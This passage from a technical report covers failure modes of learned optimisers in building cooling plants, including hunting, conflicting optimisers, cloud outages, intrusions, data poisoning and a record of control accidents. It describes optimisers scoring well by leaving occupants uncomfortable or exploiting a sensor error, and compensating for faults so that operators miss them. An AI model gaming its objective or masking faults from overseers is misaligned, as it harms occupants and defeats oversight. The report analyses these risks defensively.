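| Product quality | A column run closer to its limit on the one impurity it measures | Failed laboratory samples | Test for other impurities under each controller |
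| Energy on another meter | Warmer air or water | A site bill that doesn't fall | Alternate the controllers and read the site meter |

These five chains are inferred from the objectives and ordinary engineering, not drawn from accidents. The usual response is to measure the missing quantity and constrain it. If nobody can measure it yet, the optimiser should have a narrower range for that setpoint.

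Reward exploitation happens when software earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The earlier simulations came close to this, but the software did not use a clever trick. The comfort penalties were so low that settings that left occupants uncomfortable scored higher.

Rewarding a margin inside the comfort limits can discourage such behaviour. The score in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* is highest at the middle of the comfort range and falls towards the edges. Using this score takes more energy than using one that treats every comfortable temperature alike, but it leaves room for errors in the sensors and the model.

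The closest example from a live system is the 47 °F setpoint. If the main thermometer was wrong, BCOOLER was exploiting a measurement error that could not have been detected from its own data.

### How an optimiser hides a failing machine

The same ability to compensate can hide a fault in a machine. According to Big Ladder Software's *operational faults*, a reference page for building simulation, a clogged air filter changes the fan's pressure and energy use. It can also reduce the airflow, which makes the heating and cooling coils transfer heat less well. Under fixed setpoints, the rooms may get warm enough for somebody to complain. An optimiser can send colder water to compensate, so the rooms stay comfortable and nobody changes the filter.

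Operators miss many such faults even without an optimiser. According to the Washington State University Energy Program, many common faults reduce efficiency before anyone notices a change in comfort. An optimiser that compensates well for a fault can delay that notice further. This is inferred from how optimisers work, and none of the live trials measured it.

The compensation uses up the plant's reserve. Suppose each of two chillers can supply 500 tons when clean, but dirt has cut this to 430. In spring the building needs 700 tons, which the plant can still supply. On the first very hot day the building needs 900, but the two chillers can supply only 860 at full load. The water starts to warm, and the operators learn of a fault that has been growing for months only when they need the lost capacity.

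Fault-detection software may not give an earlier warning. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reports that its model detected more than 99% of faults on average, in tests with 500 simulated events of each type. But the paper adds that the model can detect a fault only when the fault changes the building's behaviour. If an optimiser keeps the room temperature normal despite a fault, such a model lacks the evidence to detect it.

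Daily retraining also hides the change. If a dirty chiller's power use rises by 0.1% a day, each new model can learn most of the rise, so its prediction errors stay small. After 90 days, the chiller uses about 9% more power than it did when clean, without triggering any alarm on prediction error. The owner should keep a copy of the model from just after the last cleaning and compare its predictions with the metered power. The copy is used only for monitoring.

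Operators should also monitor how hard the plant has to work to achieve its normal temperatures:

- the power used per ton of cooling, at the same load and in the same weather;
- the gap between a chiller's setpoint and the main-pipe reading, when one chiller is running;
- how often two chillers share a load that one used to carry;
- how close the fans, pumps and valves are to full output.

A 47 °F setpoint that produces a 45 °F reading should lead to a calibration check, even if the optimiser has adapted to it.

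A monthly test with fixed setpoints gives the clearest evidence. Operators hold the same water temperatures, flows and number of machines for an hour or two, at a similar load and in similar weather each time, and record power and temperatures. The optimiser can't compensate during the test, so any change since the previous month comes from the equipment or its sensors. A rehearsal of the fallback sequence can serve as this test if its setpoints are fixed.

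Engineers have long designed controllers to tolerate faults. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which classifies faults in ventilation systems, describes fault-tolerant control as isolating and eliminating the source of a fault, as well as reducing its effects. An ordinary optimiser only reduces the effects. The plant therefore needs a limit on how far the optimiser can compensate for a fault without alerting anyone. For example, an alarm and a repair order could be triggered when power rises 5% above the saved model's prediction, or when thermometers differ by the 1 °F suggested earlier.

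An alarm saves no energy until someone repairs the fault. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) assumes in its calculations that people correct every fault as soon as the software detects it, but acknowledges that in practice faults persist and keep wasting energy. The repair order should have a named person and a date. Until the repair is complete, the optimiser's limits should reflect the weaker machine, so that it doesn't stop a chiller the plant still needs.

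## Failures of interaction, communication and security, and the accident record

A plant can malfunction because of the way its parts affect one another, or because of the links between them, even when its sensors are accurate, its machines work properly and its optimiser has a good model.

### Hunting

A plant is hunting when it keeps swinging above and below its target. This often starts when an optimiser corrects a setpoint before the previous correction has taken effect.

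In an invented example, an optimiser wants the water in the main pipe to be 45 °F, and it is now 42 °F. The chiller's own thermometer may disagree with the one in the main pipe, so the optimiser doesn't simply send 45 °F. Every five minutes, it takes its last setpoint and adds the number of degrees by which the main pipe falls short. But a new setpoint takes ten minutes to reach the main pipe. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the water there doesn't change at all until then, and then changes fully.)

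| Minutes | Main pipe (°F) | New setpoint (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 45 |
| 5 | 42 | 48 |
| 10 | 45 | 48 |
| 15 | 48 | 45 |
| 20 | 48 | 42 |
| 25 | 45 | 42 |
| 30 | 42 | 45 |

At five minutes, the first correction hasn't reached the main pipe, so the optimiser repeats it. The water overshoots to 48 °F, the optimiser corrects twice in the other direction, and after half an hour the plant is back where it started. The cycle repeats until someone intervenes. The local controller delivers every setpoint on time and each correction matches the latest reading, yet the water is 3 °F above the target a third of the time.

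If the optimiser waits 15 minutes between commands, it reads 45 °F before it acts again and doesn't change the setpoint. It can also keep its five-minute cycle and correct only a quarter of the gap each time, which brings the water to 44.7 °F in half an hour with no overshoot. A rate limit of half a degree per command helps less, because it shrinks the swing from 6 °F to 1 °F but doesn't end it.

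Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe setpoints as arriving at intervals many times longer than the local controller's measurement interval. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't prevent hunting. If a chiller controller measures once a second and receives a setpoint every five minutes, the setpoint interval is 300 times the measurement interval, and the water temperature in the example would still swing. The setpoint interval should depend on how long the plant takes to settle, which an engineer can measure by moving the setpoint 1 °F and timing the change at the thermometer the optimiser uses.

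Hunting is easy to find in a log. The setpoint in the example changes direction four times an hour, which should be rare in steady weather. To find the cause, operators can hold the setpoint fixed for an hour. If the swing stops, the optimiser was contributing to it; otherwise, the local controller probably needs tuning.

### Machines that start and stop too often

The same problem can affect whole machines. The BCOOLER data showed that one chiller uses less energy than two at low load and more at high load. At some load in between, the two options use the same energy, and near that load a passing cloud is enough to change which is better. An optimiser that always picks whichever uses less energy will keep starting and stopping the second chiller for very little energy saving.

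BCOOLER's two-hour rule prevents the most frequent switching, but it still allows a chiller to switch on or off 12 times a day, including six starts. An owner can discourage starts further by assigning each one an energy penalty. If the penalty is 30 kWh and the chiller must run for at least two hours, a two-hour run is worthwhile only if it saves more than 15 kW on average.

### Optimisers that work against each other

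A building may have one vendor's optimiser for the chiller plant and another's for the fans. Suppose the first raises the chilled-water setpoint to 46 °F to save energy, while the second calculates that the rooms need 43 °F water to stay cool. If both can write the setpoint, it alternates between the two values and the chiller never settles. If only the first can write it, the second may speed up the fans instead, and the extra fan power can exceed the chiller's saving.

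Two optimisers on one site can disturb each other while each vendor truthfully reports that its own software is working. CISA lists cascading failure among the risks of AI in plants, because AI can tie actions more tightly together. The owner should assign each setpoint to only one optimiser and judge both by the same site meter and comfort limits. Holding one optimiser's setpoints fixed for a day will show how much of the movement comes from the other.

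Optimisers in different buildings can also interfere with each other through the electricity grid, even if they share no equipment. If optimisers in 500 buildings respond to the same price signal at five o'clock by cutting 200 kW each, the grid loses 100 MW of demand within one five-minute cycle. When the high price ends at seven, all 500 start cooling their warm rooms at once, and demand may jump above its usual level. If the vendor instead spreads the start times evenly over an hour, demand changes by only about 8 MW every five minutes. An owner testing a single building would see a saving and no side effects, and so would not notice the problem. This example is a calculation, and none of the live trials described earlier tested for the effect.

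### Lost and late messages

A delay between the plant and the optimiser has the same effect as a slower plant. In the hunting example, a 15-minute cycle worked because the water settled in ten minutes. If a congested network delivers the readings ten minutes late, the effect of a setpoint takes 20 minutes to appear, and the swing between 42 and 48 °F returns, now repeating every 90 minutes. Engineers therefore need to include network delay when they measure how long the plant takes to settle. CISA warns that cloud-based control can add delay, and advises owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site or without a constant internet connection.

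A link that fails and recovers can also deliver old commands. If a server stores commands during a three-hour break, 36 sets may reach the plant within seconds of reconnection. The acceptance check should reject commands based on old readings. It should also reject any command with a lower sequence number than the last one it accepted, in case messages arrive in the wrong order.

A cloud outage can last much longer than a network fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure at Amazon's cloud business that lasted 14 and a half hours, from 2:48 am to 5:20 pm in Virginia, where the fault occurred. A five-minute optimiser would normally send 174 sets of commands in that time. AWS doesn't mention any effect on building control, but an optimiser that depended on the failed services could have been out of action for the whole working day. An hour-long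 rehearsal of the fallback sequence doesn't prepare a plant for an outage of that length.

The disruption also came in three separate periods, so an optimiser that resumed control whenever its connection returned could have alternated with the fallback sequence several times in one day. This is another reason for the manual restart that BCOOLER's sites used.

### One fault at many sites

A vendor's update can install the same mistake in a hundred plants overnight. Suppose the mistake has a 5% chance of causing visible trouble at any one site on any one day. If the vendor updates all 100 sites at once, it should expect trouble at about five of them on the first day. If it updates two sites first and waits a fortnight, it has a 76% chance of finding the mistake before it reaches the other 98. Waiting helps only with faults that can appear during that fortnight. A July trial won't reveal a fault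 in free-cooling mode, which runs in cold weather, so the vendor should choose the first sites and the season to suit the change.

People can also apply a change too widely by hand. During a cooling failure in London, engineers meant to route internal traffic away from one affected zone but routed it away from all three zones in the region, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). They took about six hours to correct this. The error involved network traffic, but a vendor's engineer could similarly apply a temperature limit meant for one hospital to others.

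Shared software also weakens backups. A company may keep a second data centre in case the first overheats, but if the same optimiser runs both, one bad update can overheat them together. The second site should stay on the older version until the first has run the new one for some weeks.

### False readings and unauthorised setpoints

An intruder could harm a plant through its optimiser by changing a setpoint or by falsifying the readings the optimiser receives. False readings are the harder problem, because the optimiser then sends the harmful setpoint from a trusted account. If the false readings also enter the training data, the next model learns from them. CISA calls this data poisoning and advises owners to include it among the possible attacks they consider.

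CISA's main advice on connections is to let data flow out of the plant without giving anyone outside a permanent way in. This is easy in shadow or advisory mode, when no command has to return automatically. But setpoints from a closed-loop optimiser in the cloud have to reach the plant. One solution is to run the optimiser on site, so that only data leave. Another is for the plant to fetch the setpoints from an outside server at fixed times, without allowing the server to open a connection to the plant.

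The optimiser's account should be able to write only the setpoints on the approved list, at one site. If a vendor uses the same password at 100 sites, one theft exposes all of them. The vendor also needs to protect the optimiser's configuration file, which lists the plant's sensors, setpoints and limits in one place. CISA notes that engineering records stay valuable to attackers for a long time.

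None of these measures helps if the intruder has already taken over the optimiser, but the limits in the plant's own controllers still do, because they apply whoever sends the setpoint. To detect false readings, operators need a second source that doesn't pass through the same network, such as a thermometer on the pipe that they can read in person. CISA suggests training operators to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses.

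### The record with a learned optimiser in control

As far as published accounts show, none of the accidents described below happened while a learned optimiser was in control. These are well-publicised cases, not the result of a systematic search of accident databases, so they can't rule out that such an accident has happened.

The events closest to accidents occurred in the live trials, and they were minor. BCOOLER sometimes found no permitted action, and sometimes control reverted to the plant. Luo and colleagues report no injury or damaged equipment from either. In the Indiana house, the harm was discomfort, which the occupants complained about three times. The controller's incomplete objective caused the discomfort, and the fixed minimum setpoint limited how low the controller could set the temperature.

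### Accidents of conventional automation

Conventional automation has a longer record than AI optimisation, and some of its failures could happen in the same way with an optimiser. *Data Center Controls Reliability*, written by engineers who design cooling controls, says that poor control design and implementation cause more major cooling failures in data centres than mechanical faults do. This claim rests on the engineers' experience rather than a count of failures, but several of the cases below fit it.

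The clearest failure of interaction happened at an AWS data centre in Tokyo in August 2019. The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades* reports that a bug in third-party control software made it exchange too many messages with the cooling equipment, until the control system stopped working. The cooling should then have gone to maximum, but in one part of the site it shut down instead. Tech Monitor reports that the operators could see very little of the equipment's condition and had to inspect and reset it by hand. Some of the controllers on the air-handling units had also stopped responding. Servers began to overheat and shut down at 8:36 pm Pacific time, and the chillers were running again at 11:21 pm, according to the AWS statement reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. The cooling was therefore impaired for at least two and three-quarter hours,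 since it must have failed before the first server did.

AWS later disabled the failover mode that had triggered the bug. That mode was meant to keep the cooling running but had helped to stop it, which is a good reason to test fallbacks under realistic network traffic and not only by unplugging a cable.

A data centre in the Netherlands lost its cooling in July 2026 after a voltage drop that lasted three milliseconds. According to Google Cloud (2026), which rented space there, the drop knocked the chiller controller offline, so the controller didn't send the water pumps a restart signal. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. The spare cooling was unavailable because of construction work. The hall reached 44 °C just over two hours after the voltage drop.

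The chillers stopped correctly, since running without water could have damaged them, and the pumps were waiting for a signal, as designed. Staff restored cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual, and the site has since given the chiller controllers their own temporary battery supply. An optimiser could not have helped here, but a plant with one depends on small control devices in the same way, and its owner should check that the pumps can run when those devices have failed.

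An outage at a Singapore data centre in October 2023 began when a contractor upgrading the site mistakenly sent a signal that closed the valves on its chilled-water storage tanks, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*. A range check would have let the command through, as with the valve request in the NAMUR demonstration. Two banks used the site, and TechSpot's *Two Singapore banks were unable to process transactions* reports 2.5 million failed payments and cash-machine transactions. Both banks' backup arrangements also failed, one of them because of a mistake in the network settings.

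In July 2022, several redundant cooling systems at a Google Cloud data centre in London failed together in extreme heat. Three and a half hours after the first alert, engineers switched the servers off to protect them. Google Cloud doesn't explain why the cooling systems failed or say what controlled their setpoints. Google had been using AI to control cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, but its account doesn't link AI to this failure.

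*SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) describes a chilled-water failure at Brookhaven, an American research laboratory, at about 11 in the morning. Monitoring software automatically shut down the computers in the room at around one o'clock. In the Netherlands, some storage equipment shut itself down after about 70 minutes. One to two hours is enough time for an operator on site to act, but not much for someone who has to travel. A hall with more heat per square metre would allow less time.

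### Oldsmar and Maroochy Shire

In February 2021, somebody raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to about 11,000 parts per million at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. The plant used lye to control the water's acidity. An operator saw the change and reversed it. *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) treated the change as an unlawful intrusion, and politicians cited it for years as an example of a cyberattack.

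That account is now doubtful. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. A former city manager said the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it. A water industry security group had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left two zeros on the end. The sheriff's office still had the case open when CyberScoop asked.

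The system accepted a setpoint 110 times the usual value. A local limit of, say, 150 parts per million would have stopped it whether it came from an intruder, a typing error or an optimiser. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports that the operator noticed in time, and that the city manager initially said acidity alarms would otherwise have alerted staff. The operator had reportedly seen a remote login that morning and ignored it because colleagues often connected that way. Separate accounts for each person and each program would make such a login easier to question.

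The attack in Maroochy Shire, Australia, is a clearer case of unauthorised control. A former employee used remote access to release about a million litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and residential areas, according to Forrester's *(Likely) First Cyberintrusion Into An American Water Treatment System*. The same risk exists when an engineer leaves an optimiser's vendor and nobody changes the password.

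| Event | Setpoint or command | What failed | What held | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 2019 | No wrong setpoint reported | Control software, then the switch to full cooling | Operators' manual resets | Some servers overheated and shut down |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Lye raised to about 11,000 ppm | No limit rejected the value | The operator, with acidity alarms in reserve | None |
| Brookhaven, 2021 | None reported | Chilled-water circulation | Automatic shutdown of computers | Lost computing time |
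| London, 2022 | None reported | Several cooling systems at once | Engineers switched servers off | About 18 hours of disruption |
| Singapore, 2023 | Valves told to close | Nothing stopped the command | Nothing reported | 2.5 million failed transactions |
| Netherlands, 2026 | Pumps not told to restart | Chiller controller | Automatic and manual shutdown of machines | Nearly 15 hours of disruption |
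| Maroochy Shire | Commands that released sewage | Control of remote access | Nothing reported | About a million litres of sewage |

In the four data-centre cases where a protective step worked, the step was either fixing the cooling by hand or switching off the computers. Switching off the computers suits a server hall because it stops them producing heat. A clinic has no equivalent because its patients would still need cooling.

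### What the lack of AI cases can mean

One explanation for the lack of recorded accidents is that too few optimisers have run for long enough. As an invented example, suppose conventional control causes a serious accident once in 1,000 plant-years, and optimisers have run for 200 plant-years in total. If optimisers were just as safe, the chance of no accident so far would be 82%. If they were five times as dangerous, it would still be 37%, so the absence of accidents would be weak evidence that they are as safe as conventional control. The actual public evidence for closed-loop operation comes from a modest number of sites, few of which have published more than a few months of results.

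Accidents may also go unreported. Most of the data-centre failures above became public because thousands of customers noticed them. When an optimiser spoils a batch of chemicals or overheats an office, the owner may have no duty to report it and a good commercial reason to keep it private. If only one serious accident in ten became public, the chance of finding none in the public record in the five-times-as-dangerous case would rise from 37% to 90%. People who do report an accident might also blame "a cooling failure" without mentioning the software that chose the setpoints.

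The third explanation is that limits, interlocks and operators are stopping bad setpoints before they do harm, as the operator did at Oldsmar. Only this explanation would be reassuring. Owners could test it with records they already have, because these protections produce rejected commands, automatic handovers and trips when they work. If many owners published how often each of these happened per year of operation, with and without the optimiser, others could see whether bad setpoints are rare or the protections are catching many of them.
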